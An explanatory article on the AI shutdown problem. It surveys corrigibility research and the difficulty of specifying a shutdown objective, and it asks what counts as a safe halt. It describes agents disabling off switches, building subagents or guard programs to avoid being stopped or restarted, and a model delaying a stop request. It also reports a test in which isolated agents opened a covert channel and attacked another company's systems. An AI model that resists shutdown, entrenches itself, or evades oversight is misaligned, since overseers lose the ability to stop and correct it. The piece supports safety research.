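# What a shutdown utility function should tell an agent to do after the stop signal

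## Why would an agent need a separate objective for shutting down?

A shutdown utility function is an objective for an artificial agent to pursue after someone tells it to stop. The term is used in research on corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Researchers study this property because a capable agent with a badly chosen goal may have reasons to resist those attempts. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong proposed an agent with two objectives, one for ordinary work and one that takes over when a stop signal arrives, such as the press of a button. They had several ideas about how the agent might switch from work to shutdown, but acknowledged that they did not know how to write the shutdown objective itself.

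### Why an off switch may not be enough

The proposal concerns an idealised agent called an expected-utility maximiser. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every available action, the agent estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's number and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that a maximiser "wants" something is shorthand for this calculation.

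Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise. If the robot sets off at once, there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, so its expected utility is 0.9. If it disables its off switch first, and the detour brings a 2% risk of spilling the coffee, its expected utility is 0.98. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival itself. The example adapts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which is the starting point of *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026). Russell claims that more or less any definite objective produces the same result.

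Researchers dispute whether the argument applies to real systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for human wishes, and that these can outweigh whatever it would gain by staying on. He adds that an agent should treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would do more harm than it had estimated. Tests of current language models give some support to both sides. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models on them, 63,000 times in all. On three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases, sometimes after verifying the request's digital signature. These rates are low, and the models do not maximise an explicit utility function, so the results cannot settle what a maximiser would do.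 Thorstad's objection mainly concerns how likely and how dangerous resistance is. The 2015 proposal needs a weaker premise, that programmers may get an agent's goals wrong and will then want it to stop even though those goals favour continuing.

A plain power switch meets that need in simple machines. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers can fit with an emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can damage. He thinks the problem becomes hard once an agent can create or take control of new equipment without limit, and he counts any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection as able to do this. Soares and colleagues write that such an agent might consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking physical access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or constructing new agents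 without a button.

Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's program while leaving its goals alone doesn't help much either. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote, explains why. Suppose a program searches for ways to produce paperclips, can edit its own code, and correctly predicts that the shutdown routine will lead to fewer paperclips. Deleting the routine will then be one of the good strategies its search finds, because the goal directs the search and the routine conflicts with that goal.

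An agent needs a separate objective for shutting down because a power switch is only reliable if the agent has reason to leave it alone. Soares and colleagues explored changing the agent's utility function so that it ranks shutting down above everything else once someone has pressed the button. The agent then has no reason to delete its shutdown routine, and it has some reason to write one if the programmers forgot.

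### The model of 2015

The model has three time steps.

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁, from a finite set A₁.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, which tells it whether they pressed. The probability of each observation depends on a₁, since what the agent does can affect whether people reach for the button.
3. The agent takes a final action, a₂, from a finite set A₂.

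A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence, and the agent plans backwards. For each first action and observation, it finds the final action with the highest U. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected U, given that it will take those final actions.

The programmers assemble U from two parts. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want done, and they do not trust it; if they did, they would have little use for a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. In the simplest combination U equals U_N when nobody has pressed the button and U_S when somebody has. Soares and colleagues set five conditions, which they call desiderata, for a satisfactory U:

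1. After a press, it gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press by other means.
4. It favours the building of subagents (other programs or machines that the agent creates or directs) and of successors only to the extent that these obey shutdown commands too.
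5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The paper presents its editable utility function and red button as a toy model, a small formal problem for studying correction in general, and not as a prediction about real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing the model to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. Modern AI systems acquire their preferences in training, and nobody writes them down. But a researcher who cannot say what an ideal agent should aim for after the stop signal is poorly placed to train a messier one to do it.

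To have something to calculate with, Soares and colleagues supplied a toy version of U_S. It relies on a predicate, Sh, which is true of those final actions that constitute a shutdown and false of the rest. After a press,

U_S(a₁, press, a₂) = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and c_low if it is false,

where c_high is the larger of two constants. Taken alone, U_S produces the same behaviour whether the gap between the constants is 1 or 1,000. Their size matters only when U_S stands beside U_N in a single formula, because an agent that expects more utility on one side of the button than on the other has a motive to interfere with it.

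The toy model works because someone has already picked out the right actions in A₂ and put them in Sh. That is easy when A₂ is a short list that the model-builder wrote. But a capable agent's final action could be any sequence of commands to any equipment within its reach, and nobody knows how to pick out the right sequences.

Sh also depends only on the agent's last action, so the state of the world afterwards doesn't affect the score. The score also has only two possible values. Suppose one final action halts the computer, and another opens a valve in a chemical plant and then halts the computer. If Sh is true of both, both earn c_high, and the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless one. A designer could make Sh false of the action that opens the valve, but then Sh would need a rule for separating good shutdowns from bad ones, and U_S was supposed to provide that rule.

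### Why the agent's earlier actions count

Soares and colleagues abandoned the simple version of the shutdown utility function, U_S, in the same paper, once they allowed the agent to build things. Suppose the agent's first action, a₁, is to build a machine that does not respond to the button. When the programmers press it, the agent switches off its own computer. Sh is true of that final action, so the agent receives c_high even though the machine keeps working. They concluded that U_S cannot depend only on the final action, such as whether the original hardware turns off. It must also depend on a₁, including whether the agent has created a successor that nobody can stop. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. An adequate U_S would penalise this agent if the machinery failed to come to a safe halt after the button was pressed.

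The notation changes little, but whoever writes the revised U_S has much more to specify. The toy U_S classifies actions, whereas the revised one scores histories, so its writer must say which arrangements of machines, software and unfinished work count as the agent having stopped. The agent cannot change a₁ once the signal arrives, but a₁ still affects which final action is best. An agent that has built nothing can cut its own power, but one with cranes in motion may have to keep running until it has brought them to rest.

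A U_S of this wider kind should also give the agent enough reason, before any signal, to take the extra trouble of building machines that can be stopped. This works only if the formula that combines U_S with U_N preserves that incentive, and utility indifference, the main formula that Soares and colleagues tried, does not.

Carey and Everitt (2023) built the same lesson into a more general model in *Human Control*. They distinguish the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which they define as covering the system and any subagents. An agent can therefore decide to obey and still not shut down, because a subagent it created earlier keeps running. The toy predicate cannot represent this case because it treats deciding to shut down and being shut down as the same thing.

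### Two problems in one

In another Arbital article, *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) divided the task in two. The first part is to find a utility function that actually means "suspend yourself safely to disk", that is, save your state and stop running. The second is to build an agent that switches to that function when someone presses a button, but doesn't want to press the button itself or prevent anyone from pressing it.

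The switching half concerns incentives, and a researcher can study it without considering what the two utility functions contain. The Arbital article on utility indifference calls it the switch problem, states it for an arbitrary pair of functions, U_X and U_Y, and explicitly assumes that a satisfactory shutdown utility function is available. The writing half is to decide which of the possible states of the world after the signal the agent should rank highest.

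Desiderata 2 and 3 depend only on how the agent switches objectives. Desideratum 4 depends on both the switching and U_S, because the combined function has to give the agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable, and U_S has to account for any subagent that is still running.

Making an agent switch reliably to its shutdown utility function, U_S, does not make up for a bad U_S. An agent that switches perfectly, without trying to influence the button, will then pursue whatever U_S ranks highest with all the ability it had been putting into its normal work. In the three-step model, nothing follows the final action, so the programmers cannot correct a mistake in U_S later. The button protects them against errors in the normal utility function, U_N, but the model includes no equivalent protection against errors in U_S.

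Soares and colleagues treat the problem of specifying U_S, the shutdown utility function, as unsolved in two places. When they first assume that the programmers have a specification, a footnote calls the assumption "unrealistic" and says that defining safe shutdown behaviour is "a difficult problem in its own right". In their closing discussion, they suggest that an agent on a single computer that has hardly affected the outside world could suspend itself to disk and turn off the power, but they only raise questions about what an agent should do if it has started to put up a building.

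The descriptions of U_S in these sources also differ. Yudkowsky's summary describes suspending to disk. The article on utility indifference describes an agent that halts its tasks with as little further impact as possible and then stops optimising. The 2025 supplement uses the phrase "shut down with a minimum of further side effects", and adds that it is "magically and unrealistically" assuming the ability to specify such a function. An agent could satisfy one description and violate another. Suspending at once may have large side effects if the agent is in the middle of something, and keeping the side effects small may require it to go on working for a while.

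### What would count as an adequate function

A third article, Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, covers only how to write U_S. It treats U_S as a special case of the low-impact problem, the open question of how an AI system could carry out a task while changing as little else as possible. It warns that this case "probably seems deceptively trivial" and then sets two tests.

The function must make a generally intelligent agent switch off and do nothing else, even though the same agent would make paperclips if its designers had given it a paperclip objective. This condition ensures that the harmless behaviour results from the utility function rather than from an inability to act. It excludes a rock, which does nothing harmful after a stop signal only because it does nothing under any objective, and a weak program that halts because it lacks the means to do anything else.

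The function must also be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent would shut down safely even if every other outcome were available to it as a primitive action, something it can bring about in a single step. Safety therefore can't depend on what the agent is unable to do, as most everyday assurances about machines do. A harmless shutdown must score highest among all possible outcomes. This is stricter than the requirement in Yudkowsky's *Shutdown problem* that safe suspension be the function's "attainable optimum". What is attainable depends on the agent's abilities, so a function that is safe for today's agent could give a higher score to a harmful outcome that only a later, more capable agent could reach.

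The toy U_S doesn't meaningfully pass either test. It works inside the model because A₂ contains only hand-picked options. If the agent had every outcome as an option, U_S would assign c_high to every final action for which Sh is true, however much damage some of them do along the way.

The Arbital article also rules out a function that gives all outcomes the same utility. An agent with this function would not necessarily stay still, because every action would score the same and its behaviour would depend on details of its construction that the function leaves open. Its internal processes might keep running, and the resulting behaviour could be coherent and harmful. An adequate U_S therefore has to rank harmless behaviour above the alternatives.

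In addition to U_S, the article describes a more ambitious "abort" utility function, under which the agent would also cancel its earlier plans and actions in a low-impact way and keep its log files when it suspends. The article recommends solving plain shutdown first because it is the easier problem. But the two problems may be hard to separate. An agent with unfinished work has to do something about it, even if that means leaving it as it is, and a utility function that ranks outcomes will rank that choice along with the others.

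### Later work

Most researchers who took up the shutdown problem after 2015 worked on switching and assumed that U_S was available. Holtman restates the five desiderata, describes U_S only as defining shutdown behaviour, and constructs an agent that meets all five in his model. His running example is a car factory with a button that means "stop making petrol cars". A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1, so after the press the agent makes electric cars and nothing shuts down. The example is sound for studying switching, since any second objective will serve, but it shows how little the content of U_S matters to that line of work.

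*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Its theorems concern the agent's preferences about the button, and it uses "shut down" in the everyday sense. The opening impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) treats shutdown as a single action, OFF, which always leads to an empty state with zero reward from then on. By definition, the agent leaves nothing behind in that state, though a separate part of Nayebi's framework penalises side effects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown as a variable that is either 1 or 0. A forum post, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, assumes that both utility functions are available but immediately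 acknowledges that nobody knows how to construct them.

The imbalance is understandable because the MIRI researchers were interested in shutdown mainly as the smallest example of an AI system that lets people change its goals. In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares partly regret framing the puzzle as normal operation versus shutdown. They needed U_S only as a placeholder, but it is half of the design for anyone who wants a working stop button.

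Carey and Everitt wrote that defining shutdown "has only received limited attention" since Soares and colleagues pointed out its importance, and they cited only one paper, from 2016, that had addressed it. In their view, pulling the plug is enough for simple systems, but it may be dangerous when the system is running an electricity network and useless when the system has handed its work over to other agents. They suggested that, ideally, a system that shuts down would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user. Their own formulas do not include these requirements. Their shutdown utility subtracts a fixed penalty k only if the system has not shut down. This improves on the toy predicate because their shutdown event includes subagents, but someone still has to say when the event has occurred.

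Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. He wants it to reach that goal "gracefully and quickly", without blowing up the world or releasing other powerful systems first. He grants that grace and speed, like anything else, are hard to specify precisely to an AI.

Practical tests use a predicate similar to the toy one. Biyani and colleagues count a genuine stop request as obeyed when the model returns the command TERMINATE. This is a sensible measure of willingness to stop, which is what they set out to study, but it doesn't cover the state in which the model leaves its work. In one of their tests, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled-shutdown request was authentic, then asked for a delay because it had finished repairing a piece of software but had not yet submitted the repair. This counts as non-compliance under the scoring rules because the request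 told the model to cease all activity immediately, but an operator might well have preferred to receive the finished repair.

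## Why is “do nothing” not a usable instruction?

The shortest candidate for a shutdown objective is "do nothing". Soares and colleagues illustrated its problems with an agent that has begun constructing a building when the stop signal arrives. If the agent immediately lets go of all its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles everything it has started to build, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They also distrusted any policy that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials, because it seems open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an agent satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent ordered to leave no solvents on the site could pour them into the nearest river.

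Letting go and dismantling could both be called "doing nothing", since letting go ends the agent's activity and dismantling removes its results. But dismantling takes a lot of work, and most people who say "do nothing" mean something more passive. Even then, the phrase has at least three meanings. The agent could stop preferring any outcome to any other, it could stop sending commands, or its program could stop running.

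### A building site when the signal arrives

Suppose an agent manages a small building site and has three jobs in progress when someone presses the button. A crane holds a concrete panel in the air, and the agent makes small corrections to keep the panel steady in the wind. A pump keeps a trench dry, but it runs only if the agent renews its command every few minutes. A subagent, which is a purchasing program the agent wrote last week, runs on a rented server in another city and will order steel tomorrow morning.

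The table gives five of the many things the agent could do next. All the numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Option | Chance that the original process stays off for a year | Further effect, compared with cutting the process at the signal | Distance from the site as it was before work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cut its own process at once | 0.990 | 0 | 100 |
| B. Lower the load, then suspend | 0.990 | 4 | 90 |
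| C. Do B, stop the purchasing program, hand over to the site manager, then suspend | 0.990 | 9 | 88 |
| D. Dismantle everything over three days, then suspend | 0.990 | 70 | 5 |
| E. Do B and leave a guard program that blocks restarts | 0.999 | 6 | 91 |

Under options A to D, there is a 1% chance that somebody restarts the agent within the year, by mistake or on purpose. The guard program in option E cuts that chance to 0.1%.

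The column for further effect measures how much the world after each option differs from the world after A. Option A scores 0 because it is the baseline, and it would score 0 even if the panel fell on someone. Option C scores higher than B partly because it prevents the steel from arriving, which counts as an effect because the steel would have come if the agent had vanished.

The last column uses a separate scale, on which the state of the site after A is 100. Most of the distance comes from the trench and the half-finished structure. B and C leave both alone, so they score almost the same. D removes nearly all of the distance, leaving only some disturbed ground.

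A site manager would probably ask for C, but C has the best figure in none of the three columns.

### An agent with no preferences

The building site illustrates Arbital's objection to a utility function that scores every outcome equally. If U_S is 0 for every outcome, options A to E all score 0, and so does swinging the panel out over the road. These actions all tie for the highest score, so an instruction to take the highest-scoring action doesn't distinguish between them. Better information about the site doesn't help, because every action's expected score is 0 whatever probabilities the agent assigns.

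When every option scores the same, the agent's code must still choose one, and its choice depends on how the programmer wrote it. A search that checks the options in order and replaces its current pick only with a strictly better one will return the first option. If it also replaces its pick when there is a tie, it will return the last. Another program might choose at random. If the agent keeps a queue of crane movements for the next hour, and the new objective gives it no reason to clear the queue, the crane may keep moving.

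One advantage of indifference is that an agent that values all outcomes equally has no reason to resist the people who come to unplug it, though it has no reason to let them reach the plug either. The crane movements in its queue may also put them in danger. If they do unplug it, the utility function will have contributed very little to the shutdown, because the power cut is what stopped the agent.

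A tie-breaking rule such as "when all options score the same, take the null action" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's behaviour would then depend entirely on the null action, which the designer still has to define. Making U_S almost constant doesn't help either, since a maximiser will always take an option that scores 0.001 over options that score 0.

### An agent that sends no commands

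The natural choice of null action is for the agent's program to keep running but send nothing to the crane, the pump or anything else.

On the building site, doing nothing goes wrong within minutes. The panel starts to swing without the agent's corrections, and the trench begins to fill once the pump's last command expires. The agent has taken no new action, but it had already lifted the panel, which was safe only while the agent kept controlling it. Doing nothing also prevents a handover, because the agent does not reply if the site manager asks how to run the pump by hand.

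A machine's response to a missing signal depends on its design. One controller may stop, while another continues with the last instruction it received. An explicit zero command is also ambiguous. In a hoist motor that takes commands as speeds, zero holds the load still, but in one that takes them as forces, zero lets the load drop unless a brake catches it. Formulas that use a null action as the baseline for measuring an agent's impact have the same problem.

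Engineers and lawmakers dealt with this problem in ordinary machinery long before it came up in AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, starts with escalators. Some have a "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows the steps over about a metre and a half so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps at once and can injure people if someone presses it needlessly. An international standard for electrical machinery similarly distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before removing the power.

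Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can kill people. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and a sudden halt can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even when a federal court halts an operation because it poses an imminent danger, American workplace law provides for the halt to be "effected in a safe and orderly manner".

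Process plants also provide the best argument for silence. Perez explains that in a common design, losing power or a control signal moves the plant towards a safe state that engineers defined in advance. The building site could work the same way. The crane could automatically lower its load gently when commands stop, and the pump could have its own float switch. An agent that went silent would then do little harm, at least as far as the machinery is concerned.

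This solution requires every machine in the agent's reach to have a suitable response to a loss of commands. That is feasible at a site whose owner chose the equipment, but much harder when an agent can take control of new equipment or write the control software itself, as the construction agent of Soares and colleagues does. Such an agent determines what the crane will do when commands stop, even if it gives the matter no weight. The protective layer can also become a point of failure. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers responsible for bringing the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

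### An agent whose process has ended

Killing the agent's process is option A in the table. It has an advantage over silence, since a program that no longer runs cannot resume work by itself. It makes no difference to the crane and the pump, which lose their controller either way.

The purchasing program runs on another machine and needs nothing from the agent, so it orders the steel the next morning as planned, even though the agent has stopped. If only the agent knew about the program, the site manager finds out when the lorries arrive and can no longer ask the agent about it. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown counts subagents, so the building agent has not shut down while its purchasing program is running, even if its own process ended hours ago.

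Today's AI agents have a more complicated version of the same problem, because there is no single process to kill. Perez distinguishes the model, which produces text, from the program that acts on that text. When a model "sends an email," it only produces a request, and the program, which holds the account password, carries it out. The model and the program often run on different firms' servers. Perez lists six places where people can halt such a system, and finds that halting it at any one of them stops it only partially.

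| Site of the halt | What stops | What may continue or remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Use of the blocked tool | The program, which may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | That copy of the program | The model, which still serves other users, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
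| The servers that run the model | The model's replies | The program, with requests to other services already under way |
| The processors under the model | Computing on the processors withheld | Computing on processors that a firm already owns, if the only control is a limit on exports |
| The power supply | The local equipment | Everything the agent has already changed elsewhere |

Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs that people need to reconstruct what happened. On the building site, a power cut at the office would leave the purchasing program running in another city and might erase the only record that it existed.

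The list of sites may also be incomplete, since agents can open new channels. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had intended to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not alter. Some 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez acknowledges that this channel is another site of interruption, missing from his list of six.

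A good record of what each agent has started would help. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose closed marketplaces in which many AI agents trade services under supervision. They argue that the power to interrupt an agent must come with reliable tracking of every sub-process it has started or passed to other agents. They also want procedures for safely resuming the work if the interruption was a mistake. With a record of these sub-processes, the site manager could kill the agent and then the purchasing program. But the proposal covers only what happens inside the marketplace, where the operators can log everything, so the record would not include anything an agent runs on a server it rents elsewhere.

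Even with a perfect record, a stop could not undo some effects, such as messages the agent has sent, payments it has made, and records it has changed in other people's systems. Perez calls these the "blind spot" of stopping. Tomorrow's steel order is still pending, so a halt at the right server will prevent it. If the agent placed another order yesterday, no halt will undo it. Somebody has to contact the supplier to cancel it, which is a new action, so any instruction that forbids the agent to act also forbids it to cancel.

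The damage can be much worse than an unwanted delivery. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity takes several days to return, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

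### "A halt in a safe state"

The EU's AI Act uses a more careful phrase than "do nothing". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the Act's provision on human oversight, the people who oversee an AI system classed as high-risk must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and has not yet taken effect. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, reports that the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of other products.

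The phrase improves on all three meanings of "do nothing" because it describes a condition for the system to reach without forbidding activity on the way there. The building agent may therefore keep working long enough to lower the panel. Option A does not satisfy the wording if the panel is likely to fall after an immediate cut.

The wording gives little help in choosing among the other options. B leaves the trench to flood, and whether that is safe depends on who is working in it. D ends in a safe condition, but only after three days of demolition, and the Act sets no time limit for the halt. The Act also doesn't make clear whether "the system" includes the purchasing program. If it does, B has not halted the system; otherwise, a system could satisfy the clause while programs it created kept spending money.

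Perez observes that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. He argues that for an AI agent, the answer depends on which of the sites people have stopped and what they preserved at each. He surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found none that specifies the order in which a shutdown should proceed. He found one partial answer on what to preserve, in China's 2026 rules for human-like chat services. A provider that limits or stops such a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records.

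Two American bills went somewhat further on some points, though neither has become law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when an order to stop arrives. Perez notes that neither bill specifies the sequence of the steps.

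Official guidance has so far focused on how to stop the system. In a non-binding guide to the oversight rules, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains this clause as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. One of the guide's recurring examples is a smart insulin pump. A patient who depends on the pump gets no insulin from it while it is off, so deactivating it is not enough to leave the patient safe. A European technical standard on human oversight was still in development when the guide appeared, and it may cover some of what the guide leaves out.

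"Safe state" has a clear meaning in a chemical plant because the plant does one kind of work. Its engineers can decide in advance which valves should be open and which closed, and build a system that sets them. An agent that pours concrete in the morning and negotiates with suppliers in the afternoon has no such fixed list. Its designers would need a rule that picks out the safe state for whatever the agent is doing when the signal arrives. Theoretical proposals can depend on a safe state too. Perez points out that the solution in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to one.

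## What would an agent do if told to switch itself off?

An objective can describe a state for the agent to reach instead of forbidding it to act. The simplest such state is the one in Yudkowsky's summary of the problem, in which the agent has suspended itself to disk, with its state saved in a file. The utility function is then 1 if the process is off and 0 otherwise, so the agent's expected utility is the probability that it is off.

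"Off" also needs a duration, because a process that ends at noon may be running again by one o'clock. Suppose the building-site agent's objective covers the year after the stop signal. Options A to D then score 0.990, and option E, which leaves a guard program behind to block restarts, scores 0.999, so the agent chooses E.

### Precautions without limit

Such a small gain decides the matter because the formula counts nothing else. It includes no penalty for building the guard program, or for the trouble this causes a site manager who needs the agent back. If a second guard would raise the chance of staying off from 0.999 to 0.9999, the agent builds that too. It might then destroy the spare computers and change the locks. It has a reason to stop only when any further precaution would add at least as much risk of a restart as it removes, and a capable agent may take many precautions before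 it reaches that point. In Arbital's extreme case, the agent creates a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe so that no remote accident ever switches the original back on.

Under this objective, the agent loses utility if people use the saved file to resume it. Erasing the file would make a restart less likely, so the agent has a reason to destroy the one thing that distinguishes suspension from deletion. The designer could make the utility also depend on the file's survival, but then the agent would have a reason to protect the file as well as to prevent a restart.

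In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) call this kind of behaviour entrenchment. They propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and letting them shut down in return for useful work. They derive entrenchment from three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it gives every possible event a probability above zero, and it gets utility only from reaching its goal. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips may therefore make a million, be 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, and still carry on.

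They think that a shutdown goal is much less prone to this. An agent can't take further precautions after it shuts down, so any entrenching has to come first. But trying to disempower humanity first may provoke people into blocking the agent, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. They add that an agent can wrongly believe it has made its paperclips, but an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it has not yet shut down.

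These points don't remove the guard program from option E. The agent installs the guard before suspending, to prevent a restart months later, so certainty about the present doesn't remove the reason to install it. The risk of interference does limit what the agent will try, but only loosely. With the numbers in the table, installing the guard is worthwhile as long as the chance that the attempt leaves the agent running for good is below about 0.9%. Goldstein and Robinson also note that people who catch an agent preparing something drastic can let it shut down. That may well be the sensible response, but it weakens the deterrent, because an agent that fails to install its guard then has the same 0.990 chance of staying off as if it hadn't tried.

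Goldstein and Robinson also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An agent that seeks temporary shutdown might first set up cyber-defences so that nobody can disable it for good while it is off. They expect an agent that seeks permanent shutdown to do less of this. One reader of a draft they posted online suggested that an agent seeking permanent shutdown might first permanently disempower humanity, since people could otherwise revive it. Another warned that an agent might switch itself off and on forever if it still cared about being turned off again after a restart.

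### A threshold or a deadline

The designer could ask for less than the maximum. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent estimates at least a 0.98 chance of staying off for the year, and 0 otherwise. All five options meet this threshold, so they tie, and the choice depends on details of the agent's program, as it did when every outcome had the same utility. The agent may drop the panel, demolish the site or install the guard.

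Raising the threshold makes things worse. At 0.995, only E passes. A reader's comment under Arbital's article proposes 99.999%, but for the chance that the agent runs a routine that switches off the power. If that figure were the threshold for staying off, none of the five options would reach it, and an agent that could find a more drastic precaution would take it. To set a good threshold, the designer would have to know in advance how likely an accidental restart is in every situation in which the signal might arrive. The commenter also noticed a loophole in the original version, where the agent might copy itself before running the routine. Breaking ties in favour of the option with the least further effect would give a definite answer, but the choice would then depend on an impact measure.

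If the objective sets a deadline and rewards the agent only for being off shortly after the signal, the agent gains nothing from a guard that keeps it off all year. Formal models can include such a deadline. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) lets designers decide which states count as safe, and gives the example of states in which the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment.

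On the building site, the result depends heavily on the length of the deadline. If lowering the panel takes ten minutes and the deadline is five, only option A switches the agent off in time, and the panel may fall. An hour is enough for A, B and E, and perhaps for C, so these options score about the same. Only D, which involves three days of demolition, clearly misses the deadline. The agent also still has a reason to take short-term precautions. If it doubts that a software command will end its process in time, it may cut the power to the whole site.

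A deadline also excludes everything that happens later from the objective. Someone may restart the agent by mistake the next morning, or a timer it set the week before may wake it. The agent has no reason to arrange a restart, but it also has no reason to cancel the timer.

### Counting the programs the agent wrote

The guard in option E is a subagent, so the designer could go back to the one-year objective and also require every program the agent wrote to be off. Option E then fails because its guard runs all year. A and B fail too because the purchasing program is still running on its rented server. Option C passes, and so does D if "everything" includes that program. For the first time, the option that a site manager would probably ask for ranks first under the objective, or at least ties for first.

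This works only because the list is short. The agent could do everything in C and also pay a security firm to keep people away from its computer for a year. The firm's staff are not programs, so the plan passes, and if they are as effective as the guard program, it beats C by 0.009. The agent could also weld the server room door shut, which would require no helpers.

A ban on hiring people to prevent a restart would need careful wording, because Option C also relies on someone acting after the agent has shut down. It works partly because the agent hands over to the site manager, who then keeps the pump running. The two arrangements differ in purpose, so the rule would have to refer to the agent's reasons as well as to what it set up. The rule about programs is also too broad. If the agent wrote the software for a lift in the finished building next door, that software has to stop too, even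 if someone is in the lift.

Gunter and colleagues mention a similar condition, under which a state is safe only if the agent has shut down without creating remote subagents. They concede that subagent creation may be hard to quantify in practice.

### What "itself" covers

So far, "the agent" has meant one process that starts on one computer. Many current AI systems have no such obvious boundary. A company may run the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for thousands of customers at once. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of two AI debaters arguing before an AI judge. They are three different AIs if we distinguish them by how training rewards each one. The two debaters are the same AI if we go by their similar prompts, and all three are the same if we go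 by the weights they started from.

The effect of a shutdown objective depends on what counts as the agent. If the building agent is only the process on the site computer, it can satisfy the objective while a copy keeps running elsewhere. If it is every process that uses the same weights, it must cut off all the other customers to shut itself down.

In the discussion of the draft, Gwern, who writes about AI under that name, asked Goldstein what it would mean for a swarm of model calls under one controlling program to shut "itself" off. It might mean ending a single calculation or erasing every copy of the weights. It might also cover compressed, merged or retrained versions, and new models that the system had trained itself. Goldstein replied that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some representation of what counts as itself, and that designers might define shutdown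 in terms of that representation. For agents that store their experiences in a written log, he suggested that being off could mean adding nothing more to the log.

Gwern answered that such an agent could keep the same text in working memory and carry on. He also argued that mathematical identity doesn't help, because every modified version computes a different function and so counts as something else. People want a boundary around whatever would do harm if it kept running, and he thought an agent that could draw this boundary accurately would already have solved much harder problems than shutdown.

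Goldstein and Robinson point out in a footnote that relying on the agent's own idea of itself is risky. An agent might believe that it ceases to exist whenever it changes, so it could regard itself as already shut down. Or it might regard itself as identical with all its copies and similar versions, and try to destroy the world to make sure that none of them is running.

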